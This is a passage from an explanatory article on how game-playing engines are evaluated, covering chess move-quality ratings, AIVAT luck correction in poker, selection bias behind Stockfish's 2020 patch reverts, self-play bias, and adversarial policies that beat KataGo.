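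The model's only information about chess is the engine's move values. Regan set its scale by training it on games between players with known Elo ratings, so it still depends on results. ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* describes another approach, by the researcher Alliot, which also has to be checked against results. He used Stockfish on 26,000 games to estimate each champion's chance of making a mistake, then calculated the probable result of a match between any two of them. He reports that the predictions came very close to the results of actual matches.

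### When the grader is weaker than the player

Crafty was rated about 2620, lower than many of the champions it graded. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that Guid and Bratko had measured which champion played most like Crafty. Their method would find no errors in Crafty's own play and would mark down much stronger engines whenever they disagreed with it. He cited Kasparov's crushing bishop move in a game against Nigel Short, which may have been the only way to win. Crafty penalised the move by more than two pawns and did not include it among its 20 best moves.

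Other readers had complained that Crafty was too weak to judge stronger players and might favour those of about its own strength. Guid and Bratko answered them with a calculation. Suppose three players find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions, and the computer finds it in 70%. Each position also has ten inferior moves, which are equally likely as mistakes. The computer gives a player credit if both find the best move or if both make the same mistake, so

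reported accuracy = p × q + (1 − p)(1 − q)/10,

where p is the player's true accuracy and q the computer's. The players get 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. The figures are too low, but the order is right, and the computer does not favour the player whose strength matches its own.

This calculation assumes that the computer and the players make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that when the computer goes wrong, the weakest player makes the same mistake half the time and finds the best move the other half. This player still finds the best move in 70% of positions, but now also agrees with the computer in 70%, and so ranks above the player who finds the best move in 90%.

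In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis of human champions with three stronger engines and at many search depths. Capablanca always came out ahead of Max Euwe, who came out ahead of Steinitz. The rankings of players with similar scores were less stable. Crafty ranked Karpov above Kasparov, Rybka 3 usually reversed the order, and Bobby Fischer did significantly better under Rybka 3. Riis's objection is therefore much more serious for the small differences between players. It does not overturn the large ones, although engines that share an error could all agree on a wrong ranking.

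Ratings from the 2024 Candidates tournaments, which select challengers for the world titles, show how much the choice of engine matters. The lecture notes *General Methodological Issues Seen Via Intrinsic Performance Ratings* give combined ratings for the eight players in each tournament, using four engines and two ways of weighting the moves:

| Reference engine | Open tournament | Women's tournament |
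|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11 | 2730 and 2745 | 2630 and 2650 |
| Komodo 13.3 | 2700 and 2660 | 2620 and 2595 |
| Komodo 10 | 2695 and 2700 | 2610 and 2610 |
| Stockfish 7 | 2690 and 2670 | 2630 and 2635 |

The ratings for the open tournament differ by up to 85 points, although they all describe the same moves. Each also has a margin of error of 50 to 70 points. According to the notes, these margins cover only measurement precision and do not limit conclusions about the players' underlying skill.

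Modern engines largely solve the problem of the weak grader when the players are human. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022), which proposes breaking ties in chess by the quality of play, notes that a weak engine would be unfair to a top player, but that there is little doubt the latest Stockfish on strong hardware is the better player. No such superior judge exists for Stockfish itself. If the current version graded a patched version at the same search depth, it would rate every changed move as equal to or worse than its own, so no patch could score higher than the current version. A much longer search would make the current version a better grader, but it would still share most of its evaluation errors with the patched version.

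Riis also identified a problem that even a perfect grader would have. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against perfect play. Some of those moves make it much harder for a real opponent to avoid mistakes, and how much this helps depends on the opponent. In a test match, this advantage affects the score without anyone having to define it.

### Subtracting luck in poker

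In poker, a weak grader can improve a measurement without biasing it. Results there are very noisy because so much depends on the cards. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that estimates the luck at each step and subtracts it. The method needs a value function, which estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from a given situation. When a card is dealt, AIVAT adds a correction to the player's result:

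correction = average estimate over all possible cards − estimate for the card that came.

Suppose two cards are equally likely, and the estimates are a gain of 10 chips after one and a loss of 6 after the other. The average is a gain of 2, so the correction is −8 for the good card and +8 for the bad card. A player who gets the good card and wins 12 chips therefore receives credit for 4.

Before the deal, the expected correction is zero even if the estimates are poor, because the probabilities of the cards are known. With estimates of +3 and +1, the corrections would be −1 and +1, which still cancel out but remove less of the luck. An error in AIVAT's value function only leaves more noise in the result, whereas a Crafty error could permanently lower one champion's score.

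Good poker players also choose at random between moves, for example by bluffing only some of the time. If the evaluator knows a program's probabilities, AIVAT can correct for these choices in the same way. It also averages over the other private cards the program could have held while acting as it did. An evaluator using AIVAT therefore examines every step of a hand without deciding whether the player acted well.

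In a million poker hands between two copies of a weak program, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from about 26 chips per hand to 8, so an evaluator would need about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Burch and colleagues found almost the same reduction when the weak program played a much stronger one, even though the estimates still came from the weak program.

The reduction was larger in a match between the poker program DeepStack and 33 professionals. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that the program won an average of 0.492 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand over 44,852 hands. AIVAT lowered the estimate slightly, to 0.486, but cut the standard deviation by 85%, which is equivalent to playing about 44 times as many hands. Li, Chen and Huang (2026) found in *AV-AIVAT* that AIVAT reduced the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by a median factor of 54 across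 15 poker agents built on language models.

A large cut in variance does not always shorten an evaluation by as much. Li and colleagues combined AIVAT with rules that let an evaluator check the results continually. Under a rule whose guarantee holds only approximately for a finite number of hands, uncorrected results took a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones to reach a precision of one big blind. Under a rule designed to give an exact guarantee, the ratio was only 1.37, because that rule has to allow for the largest possible corrected result.

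AIVAT also showed that the program Pluribus was superhuman, even though it lost chips overall in its 10,000-hand experiment against professionals. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) recounts this result and uses the same hands to show how an evaluator could abuse the method. By choosing the value function after seeing the data, Kim and Sandholm made all 14 players appear to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other value functions, they could produce overwhelming statistical "proof" that the same player had won or had lost. They conclude that evaluators must fix the value function before seeing the data. Li and colleagues relax this rule slightly by letting the value function learn from earlier hands, but never from the hand it is correcting.

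Removing luck from the results does not reveal mistakes that the opponent fails to exploit. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) used AIVAT to rate language models on 5,000 hands each against a strong program that does not adapt to its opponents. The paper illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but would lose every round to one who noticed the pattern.

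AIVAT helps little in testing chess engines because chess has no dice or cards. The main random event with known probabilities in a test game is the choice of opening and colours, and Fishtest already cancels much of its effect by playing each opening twice.

### Choosing the method by the question

Counting results is clearly better than rating moves for deciding whether to keep a patch. Each game between engines takes little compute, winning games is the purpose of the program, and counting wins doesn't require a grader stronger than Stockfish. Move ratings that vary by 85 points depending on which engine is used cannot detect a gain of 1 Elo. If each game is expensive and the odds of its random events are known, as in poker matches against professionals, AIVAT makes the results far more informative.

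Results alone can't show how one tournament's field compares with another's, because the average score in a tournament is always 50%, however well the players do. In the Candidates, the open field was 228 points ahead of the women's field in official ratings but only 76 ahead in average IPR, which suggests that the women played much closer to the men's level than their ratings implied.

A win also cannot show whether a player had secret help from an engine. Regan tests for cheating by counting how often a player's moves match an engine's and comparing the total with his model's prediction for a player of that rating. He requires checks against several engines, because even searching one move deeper can change an engine's first choice. An engine used as a grader tends to rate moves like its own more highly. This bias makes it a poor judge of strength but is useful for detecting cheating, because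 the investigator is looking for moves that resemble an engine's.

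## How can changes that each passed add up to no gain?

Every patch that enters Stockfish as an improvement has passed two rounds of games, so a few weeks of such patches should make the engine stronger. The team checks this with progress matches, in which the current version plays tens of thousands of games against a fixed past release. At the end of January 2020, one of these matches showed that the engine had become weaker.

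### The reverts of early 2020

The team had released Stockfish 11 earlier that month and had since merged several patches that had each passed testing as a gain. Geschwentner (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200123-1812*, let the engine learn from captures that its search had skipped. Savard (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200127-0805*, halved the weight of material in one part of the evaluation. Demetz (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200128-1528*, gave more credit to moves that had been best in positions that were once on the engine's expected line of play. Vizvezdenec (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200123-1803*, raised the endgame penalty for a trapped rook after watching Stockfish lose games by exchanging pieces while its rook was trapped. Another patch adjusted a bonus for restricting the opponent's pieces.

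After the bad match, the developers tested the engine with each of these five patches removed in turn. They used non-regression bounds of −1.5 and 0.5 Elo, so a removal only had to avoid noticeably weakening the engine. All five removals passed in both short and long games, and in all ten tests the version without the patch won more games than it lost. Removing all five together passed after only 7,829 long games, with 1,079 wins and 964 losses. The team reverted the five patches on 31 January. VandeVondele (2020) reports in *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* that a new progress match then gave a neutral result.

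The win and loss counts from the long games give these estimates, in Elo:

| Patch | Gain when added | Gain when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for earlier best moves (Demetz) | +3.9 ± 2.7 | +2.2 ± 2.6 |
| Skipped captures (Geschwentner) | +2.8 ± 2.1 | +1.5 ± 2.3 |
| Weight of material (Savard) | +2.3 ± 1.9 | +0.7 ± 1.7 |
| Trapped rook (Vizvezdenec) | +1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.1 ± 1.1 |

If a patch had the same effect in both tests, the estimated gain from adding it should about equal the estimated loss from removing it. Instead, adding each of the four patches seemed to help, and so did removing it.

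Two more reverts followed within days. According to *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches* (Deberger, 2020), the sixth patch was a change to the search that had gone into Stockfish 11. The seventh was a bonus for a king that crosses the middle of the board, which often helps to win an endgame. It had passed on 7 January after 15,074 long games, and the counts in *Dev Builds » 20200107-1033* (Vizvezdenec, 2020) give an estimated gain of 4.2 ± 2.9 Elo. On 2 February, xoto10 (2020) removed it as a simplification in *Dev Builds » 20200202-0611*.

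The king bonus returned three days later with its effect doubled. By then the team had made its test bounds stricter, and the new version needed 171,466 long games to pass. The counts in Vizvezdenec (2020), *Dev Builds » 20200205-1242*, imply a gain of 1.3 ± 0.8 Elo. The idea probably did help, but much less than the first test had suggested.

### Why accepted patches look better than they are

Every test result combines a patch's true value with luck. When developers keep only the patches that scored well, they keep a disproportionate number of lucky ones. This selection bias makes the average estimate for accepted patches too high.

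Its size depends on how good the submitted patches are. Michel Van den Bergh, who had written a simulator to check Fishtest's statistics, said in the discussion Deberger started that the great majority were at best neutral. He reported an earlier estimate that their true values are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of −1 Elo and a standard deviation of 1. Under that distribution, only 16% of patches help, and about one in 740 gains 2 Elo or more.

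Suppose a test measures a patch at +2 Elo with a standard error of 1, which took about 30,000 long games in 2020. The patch might really be worth 2 Elo, but such patches are rare. Patches worth nothing are much more common, and a few of them will score +2 by luck. The best estimate weights the average patch and the test result by their precision:

expected true value = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²),

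where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all patches' true values, x is the measured gain and e is its standard error. Here m is −1, x is 2, and s and e are both 1, so the answer is (−1 + 2)/2, or +0.5 Elo. There is still a 24% chance that the patch makes the engine weaker. Ten such patches would have measured gains totalling 20 Elo, but the developers should expect only 5.

More games reduce the bias. With four times as many, the standard error falls to 0.5 and the expected value rises to +1.4. With a quarter as many, the expected value is −0.4, so a patch that scored +2 would be more likely to hurt than to help. The expected value is also −0.4 if the standard error stays at 1 but the patches' true values have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on Van den Bergh's estimate.

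When applied to long games, the formula reduces the combined gain of the four patches in the table from 10.6 Elo to 3.1. Demetz's patch falls from +3.9 to +0.7, while the trapped-rook patch falls only from +1.5 to +0.9. The trapped-rook patch had the smallest measured gain, but it now has the largest expected gain because it was tested over 88,713 long games, compared with 15,797 for Demetz's.

When a patch passes a sequential test, its estimated gain is biased upward. In January 2020, Stockfish's bounds for long games were 0 and 2 Elo. A patch could reach the passing limit only if its score was above the midpoint, so every patch that passed had an estimated gain of more than 1 Elo, even if its true gain was zero. The patches that passed fastest also had the highest estimates. Stockfish's FAQ says these estimates are unbiased only if one counts the failed patches as well.

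The removal tests are strong evidence that the original estimates were too high. If each patch had been worth 1 Elo, its removal would have passed the long round only about 19% of the time, and the chance of all five removals passing would have been about one in 4,400. The revert note's numbering skips from 1 to 3, so there may have been a sixth patch that survived its removal test, but the chance of at least five removals passing would still have been about one in 870. The tests do not prove that each patch was harmful, because the bounds were so lenient that removing a patch worth half an Elo would pass the long round half the time.

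Selection bias explains a disappointing total more easily than it explains an actual loss. By the same calculation, the four patches had only about a one in 75 chance of being harmful overall. A project that merges hundreds of patches will occasionally have a batch that unlucky, and people look for an explanation mainly when a match goes badly.

### Repeated tries and loose bounds

The forum contributor lucasart gave another explanation, complaining of "pervasive p-hacking", which here means trying variants of an idea until one passes. If a test passes a worthless patch 5% of the time, the chance that five worthless variants all fail is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so at least one passes 23% of the time.

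A second round with new games greatly reduces the risk, because a patch that was lucky in the first round has no advantage in the second. If a worthless patch has a 5% chance of passing each round, its chance of passing both is 0.25%, and the chance that at least one of five worthless variants passes both is 1.2%.

In January 2020, however, the short round was much less demanding than that. It used bounds of −1 and 3 Elo, and lucasart objected that it filtered out almost nothing. The approximation for passing chances supports much of his complaint. For a patch with no effect on strength, it gives:

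| Bounds for gains (short games; long games) | Passes short round | Passes long round | Passes both | At least one pass in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 (−1 and 3; 0 and 2) | 19% | 5% | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| February 2020 (−0.5 and 1.5; 0.25 and 1.75) | 19% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 2026 (0 and 2; 0.5 and 2.5) | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

Neutral patches passed the short games as often under the February bounds as before, but harmful ones passed less often. A patch that weakened the engine by 1 Elo would have passed the old short round 5% of the time and the new one about 1% of the time. The higher precision required more games, which is why the team had not chosen the strictest possible bounds from the start.

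Even a small error rate can let many worthless changes through when there are many submissions. The Stockfish team says it tested nearly 13,000 changes for Stockfish 15 and kept the best 200. If it tested 13,000 worthless changes once each, about 120 would pass the January 2020 tests and about eight would pass under the 2026 bounds.

Fishtest's informal limit of four or five tries is a compromise, according to Stockfish's FAQ. A good idea may need several versions before it works, so allowing only one try would lose real gains. The limit applies to each idea separately, and the whole project tries thousands of ideas.

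If submitted patches followed Van den Bergh's distribution and each had one try under the January 2020 bounds, about 2% would pass, and roughly one in 30 of those would make the engine weaker. If every patch had five tries, about one in 17 passing patches would make it weaker. Repeated tries and loose bounds therefore make a bad batch more likely, but under these assumptions most accepted patches would still help. Lucasart gave no count of the tries behind the reverted patches, so his explanation is plausible but unproven.

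He also wondered whether the new method of counting games in pairs was faulty, because some tests had finished surprisingly quickly. Van den Bergh answered that anyone could check the method by simulation and that the length of a sequential test varies widely. The removal tests used the same method, so a fault in it would also cast doubt on the evidence against the patches.

### Patches that interfere with one another

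Deberger thought the reverts challenged the long-standing assumption that small, independent improvements add up. Two patches that each help alone can do harm together. For example, two changes might each make the engine search less deeply into moves that look unpromising. Either change might save time safely, but together they might make the engine overlook good moves.

Fishtest can miss such a clash because developers test many patches at once. Two patches may each pass against the same version of Stockfish, with no game testing them together until the team has merged both. In 2019, a contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish patches* suspected that this was slowing progress.

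Removing patches separately and then together can show that they interfere with each other. Suppose two patches each gain 2 Elo alone but together lose 1 Elo, compared with the engine without either patch. Removing either one takes the engine from −1 to +2, a gain of 3. Removing both takes it from −1 to 0, a gain of only 1, although the gains from the separate removals add up to 6.

In 2020, by contrast, the gains from five separate removals added up to 5.3 ± 4.4 Elo in long games, close to the 5.1 ± 3.9 gained by removing all five together. The margin on the difference is nearly 6 Elo, so the patches could still have reduced each other's gains, but these results don't show that they did. The totals are probably too high as well, because the removals had been through tests that stopped when a removal passed.

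A case from November 2019 provides better evidence of interaction. Developers had tuned the values Stockfish gave rooks on different squares, but they tested the new values against an old version that lacked recent changes to the values for other pieces. Nicolet (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20191106-1007*, suspected that the two sets of changes affected each other. The new rook values failed a non-regression test against the version just before them, and the team reverted the change.

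Marco Costalba had noticed a similar shortfall before. Writing as mcostalba in *Stockfish - single evasion extensions*, he reported that a series of patches had together gained about half of what their separate results predicted, and concluded that gains are not cumulative. But selection bias would produce the same shortfall even if the patches' true gains added up, because the separate results would be too high. To distinguish the two explanations, developers would need to retest the patches both separately and together, with the number of games fixed in advance.

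### Gains that depend on the opening book

Fishtest is more likely to select patches that suit its opening book. Even if such a patch's gain is real, it may be smaller in games that start from other positions.

More games reduce the effect of luck but do not remove this bias. Suppose a patch's gain in test games is the sum of a general value and a bonus or penalty specific to the book. If the general values again have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the book effects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of the sum is 1.25, and the general value accounts for 80% of it. A patch that gains exactly 2 Elo in an unlimited number of test games is 3 Elo better than average, so its expected general value is −1 + 0.8 × 3, or +1.4. The other 0.6 Elo would disappear with an unrelated book.

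Stockfish's FAQ reports that developers have found this bias several times, so it warns against comparing opening books by playing the current version against an older one. The current version contains patches selected with the current book, so that book would show a larger difference between the versions and appear better at detecting improvements. The developers avoid this problem by playing Stockfish against a copy with less thinking time.

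The opening book is a weak explanation for the 2020 reverts, because the removal tests presumably used Fishtest's normal book and the patches' earlier gains did not appear in those tests either.

### What progress matches can show

A progress match usually shows less than the sum of the individual gains, and the FAQ gives selection bias, from both luck and the opening book, as one reason. It also mentions the mix of computers. Stockfish's neural networks run especially fast on some processors, so the measured lead over a release without them depends on which volunteers take part. A 95% margin of error will also miss the true value in one match out of 20.

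Comparing two progress matches adds uncertainty, because each has its own error. *Stockfish patches* reports that a match of 40,000 games in mid-2019 put Stockfish 24.1 Elo ahead of version 10, a later match put it 22.8 ahead, and an unfinished one put it 23.7 ahead. The first two estimates each had a margin of error of 1.8 Elo, so the margin on their difference was about 2.5. The engine could have gained 1 Elo between those two matches or lost 3.

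Smaller matches are much less informative. In 2025 Jouni, in *Stockfish 5 months progress?*, played 400 games between the August development version and the March release, and the March release won by one point. Uri Blass replied that 400 games cannot detect small progress. Even with games counted in pairs, the margin of error would typically be about ±16 Elo. Jouni also pointed to much larger matches that showed no gain, which were better evidence of a slow period. But by the end of November, the lead measured in single-core progress matches had risen from 32 to 44.8 ± 1.3 Elo (*Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*), which is far too large an increase to be noise.

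The project says that harmful patches are very unlikely to enter Stockfish and that it plays these matches to measure progress, not to catch regressions. The estimate of one harmful patch in 30 broadly supports the first claim, even under the looser bounds of January 2020. But a progress match prompted the 2020 reverts, after every individual test had passed. Mistakes in applying the rules can also let a change through. In May 2026 the team withdrew code because its test links did not match. The code had passed a non-regression test in long games but failed one in short games. According to NCM, it was a meaningful change that should have faced the stricter bounds for gains.

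Over longer periods, the gains are much larger than these errors. Version 18 gained up to 46 Elo over version 17, according to Stockfish, and version 19 gained up to 44 over version 18. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates version 19 to 5 September 2026. These gains are the best results among the conditions tested, so they are slightly flattering. But the releases were compared in new games that were not used to choose the patches, so lucky passes in the individual tests cannot explain a lead of that size.

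## Does beating the previous version show that an engine is better?

Stockfish plays an earlier version of itself in both its release matches and its patch tests. Winning shows that the new version is better against that opponent, which usually means it is also better against other engines, though often by less. In an extreme exception from Go, researchers have trained programs that beat a superhuman engine in almost every game but lose to amateurs.

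### Faults that both versions share

Two successive versions of an engine differ by a few lines of code, so they misjudge mostly the same positions. Suppose both wrongly treat a certain attack on the king as harmless. Neither version plays the attack, so playing more games between them won't reveal the error. A patch that improves the engine's defense against the attack might even fail its test, because the extra code slows the engine and the opponent never plays that attack.

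A patch that teaches the engine to launch the attack will look better than it is. Suppose the engine can launch the attack in one game in ten, and the attack turns a draw into a win against an opponent that cannot defend. Against the old version, the patch raises the score by 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points, which is about 35 Elo. If only a fifth of other engines have the same weakness, the average gain against them is 1 percentage point, or 7 Elo. The patch is a real improvement, but most of its measured gain comes from a weakness in the old version. Developers who select patches this way risk overfitting to self-play, which means tuning the engine to beat the one opponent it meets in testing.

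CRoberson, in *Issue with self play testing*, described a change of this kind to the engine Ares. A game against another engine, Myrddin, had exposed a problem with king safety, and the change helped Ares recognise a type of attack and the defence to it. The new version gained 28 Elo against the old one. CRoberson argued that the true gain might be twice as large, because the old version never made such attacks and so the games had not tested the new version's defence.

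Other developers replied that self-play usually overstates a gain. One, Evert, explained that other opponents may be better at detecting the attack than the previous version. He thought self-play worked fairly well for adjusting the weights of features an engine already had, but that finding its weaknesses required games against other engines.

Both effects can occur in the same patch. If the defence is worth as much as the attack, then

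gain against other engines = 28 × (share that cannot defend) + 28 × (share that attack).

The gain reaches 56 Elo only if every opponent launches the attack and none can defend against it, which is unlikely. If half of them launch it and half cannot defend against it, the gain is 28 Elo, the same as in self-play.

In the same discussion, the developer of the engine Andscacs reported testing every change for a month against both the previous version and Stockfish. Changes were often good against one and bad against the other. This may reflect real differences between the opponents, but he did not say how many games he played. Noise would produce the same pattern, because a change with no effect would show a gain in one match and a loss in the other about half the time.

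### When three players beat one another in a circle

Ranking engines by a single rating assumes that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Suppose that A scores 60% against B, B scores 60% against C, and C scores 60% against A. A 60% score corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo, so adding the three leads would put A 211 points above itself, which is impossible. The best-fitting Elo ratings are equal for all three engines, which gives a predicted score of 50% in every match.

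*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined a real cycle among three Go programs. They were Zen and two variants of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One variant used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Prediction with a cyclic term |
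|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The predictions in the last column come from an extension that gives each player a rating r and two further numbers, a and b. The predicted log-odds that player 1 beats player 2 are

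r₁ − r₂ + (a₁b₂ − b₁a₂).

The numbers a and b are each player's coordinates on a plane. The term in brackets is zero if the two players lie in the same direction from the centre, and positive if player 2 is less than half a turn anticlockwise from player 1. Three players spaced evenly around a circle can therefore each beat the next, even if their ratings are equal.

Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that a player's Elo rating depends on who else is in the list. If rock, paper and scissors are three players, each certain to beat one of the others and lose to the other, they all get the same rating. Adding a second scissors player puts rock about 183 points above paper in the best-fitting ratings, although paper still beats rock every time. An engine's rating can rise in the same way when a list includes several versions of an opponent that it handles well.

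Their remedy, Nash averaging, finds a mixture of players that no single player beats on average, and scores every player against it. Two copies of scissors would share the weight that one copy would get. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), if one player beats every other, this kind of mixture consists of that player alone. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that when the method rates programs on a set of tasks, the rating may rest on only a few of them, which wastes much of the data.

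Version 2 of an engine could beat version 1, and version 3 could beat version 2, while version 3 lost to version 1. A match between two versions cannot reveal this cycle, because a cycle involves at least three. Stockfish's progress matches against a fixed past release are a partial safeguard, since they would show if a new version lost to that release, even if every new version had beaten the one before.

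### How common cycles are among strong players

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the construction, each player uses its first moves to announce its identity by placing stones on its own half of the board. Both players then look up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can be written so that the wins run in a circle, so the cycle exists, but its members are useless against ordinary opponents.

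Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that cycles are most common among players of middling skill and rare among the best and the worst. A game would look like a spinning top if it were drawn with skill as the vertical axis and the amount of cycling as the width. To test this, they built about 1,000 programs for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. The programs used tree searches of different strengths, and some tried to lose. They found the expected shape in games that people play for enjoyment, but not in games such as Blotto that theorists study.

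They then simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a group of players with the weakest available program that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through the same programs, but large enough groups nearly always reached the strongest one. Training against a single opponent was enough only in a game without cycles.

Fishtest also uses a single opponent, so this warning applies to it too. But if the spinning-top picture is right, the danger is smaller for a very strong engine, because at that level there are fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Most of the evidence for this comes from small games and from search programs that nobody had trained to exploit a particular opponent. One exception is StarCraft II, for which Czarnecki and colleagues used programs from DeepMind's AlphaStar, whose training included opponents meant to exploit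 its weaknesses.

### Unbeaten and eliminated

A different mismatch between opponents kept Stockfish out of the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in Season 10, in 2017. It did not lose a game, but it finished third because it won too few games against lower-rated engines, and only the top two reached the final.

An engine can beat another head to head and still finish below it in a tournament. Suppose engine X beats engine Y by 55% to 45%, and both score 50% against a third strong engine. Against each of five weaker engines, X scores 65% and Y scores 70%. If each pairing is worth one point, X totals 4.30 and Y totals 4.45, so Y finishes ahead. A test against the previous version only measures performance against an opponent of nearly equal strength, so it is weak evidence of how often the engine can beat weaker ones.

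One tournament is a small sample, and Stockfish beat Houdini in the next season's final. Whether Stockfish's failure in Season 10 was a fault depends on what its users want. A draw with a weak engine matters to users who want to win tournaments, but hardly matters to those who want the best result against the strongest opponent.

### Programs that learn from their own games

Self-play has a larger role in programs that also learn from it. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, started from random play and trained on games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the test for each new network. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55%, it replaced that network and generated the games for further training.

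The 55% threshold was meant to avoid "selecting on noise alone". In 400 games without draws, the standard deviation of the score is 0.5/√400, or 2.5 percentage points, so the threshold is two standard deviations above an even score. A network no better than the champion passes about 2% of the time, one that is 20 Elo stronger about 18% of the time, and one that is 35 Elo stronger about half the time. The threshold is a much looser filter than Fishtest's current two rounds, which a worthless patch passes about once in 1,700 attempts.

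Adding up the gains from such promotions exaggerates progress. A contributor to *LZ's progression*, a forum thread about the volunteer-run Go program Leela Zero, imagined a bug that made every network play at random. The rating graph would still climb, because a few networks would pass by luck. If 2% of networks passed and each promotion added at least 35 points, the graph would rise by at least 70 points per 100 networks, on average. This is faster than another contributor's prediction that the climb would be almost too slow to notice. An earlier post in *LZ's progression* (2018) called Leela Zero's published graph "far too optimistic", but its writer was unsure whether the cause was this accumulation or the lack of other opponents.

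Results near the threshold can also depend on when someone checks them. *LZ's progression* (2019) reports that in August 2019, Leela Zero's log listed one match as a pass after 708 games, with a score of 55.08%, and then as a fail after 923 games, with 53.95%. The new network won 108 of the 215 games between the two entries. A contributor suspected a server fault.

Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals when calculating ratings, because the ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". The ratings predicted results between versions of AlphaGo well. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, which implies an expected score of 87%, and it won their match 89–11.

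DeepMind later dropped the gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by continually updating a single network without requiring it to beat a champion. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero loosened its gate in March 2018 and began to accept networks that measured up to 50 Elo weaker, as the title of the discussion *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now* (2018) indicates. The next training step can correct a bad one, whereas a bad patch stays in Stockfish until someone removes it.

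Self-taught programs can remain weak at things that human beginners learn early. One example in Go is the ladder, a sequence of captures that can zigzag across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders surprisingly late in its training. Players in the *Leela Zero progress thread* said that ladders sometimes still made Leela Zero's largest networks play badly.

### Weak players that beat a superhuman program

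The strongest evidence about shared blind spots comes from a deliberate search for them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

The adversary started from random settings and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal settings. They first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved, then let KataGo search more deeply.

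The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

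They repeated the training against the protected version and got a different attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

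This adversary took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. Its results against KataGo were:

| KataGo's search per move, in visits | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (with the passing rule) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

A visit is one step of the search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The win rate at 10 million visits has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but even the low end is more than half of the games.

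A score of 97.3% would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo by Elo's formula. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary, because it does not play Go well in general. A developer who knew only the match result would have wrongly concluded that the adversary was the better player.

Other Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt and Sai.

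KataGo's developer, David Wu, had found a few years earlier that other self-taught networks also misjudged such rings. He suspected that the networks evaluate a group's safety with a local shortcut that fails when the group forms a loop. The shortcut works in nearly all ordinary games, so self-play does little to train a network to use a better method.

### What happened when researchers tried to repair KataGo

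According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, since December 2022 Wu has started about 0.1% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the attack is under way. The updated program learned to beat the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

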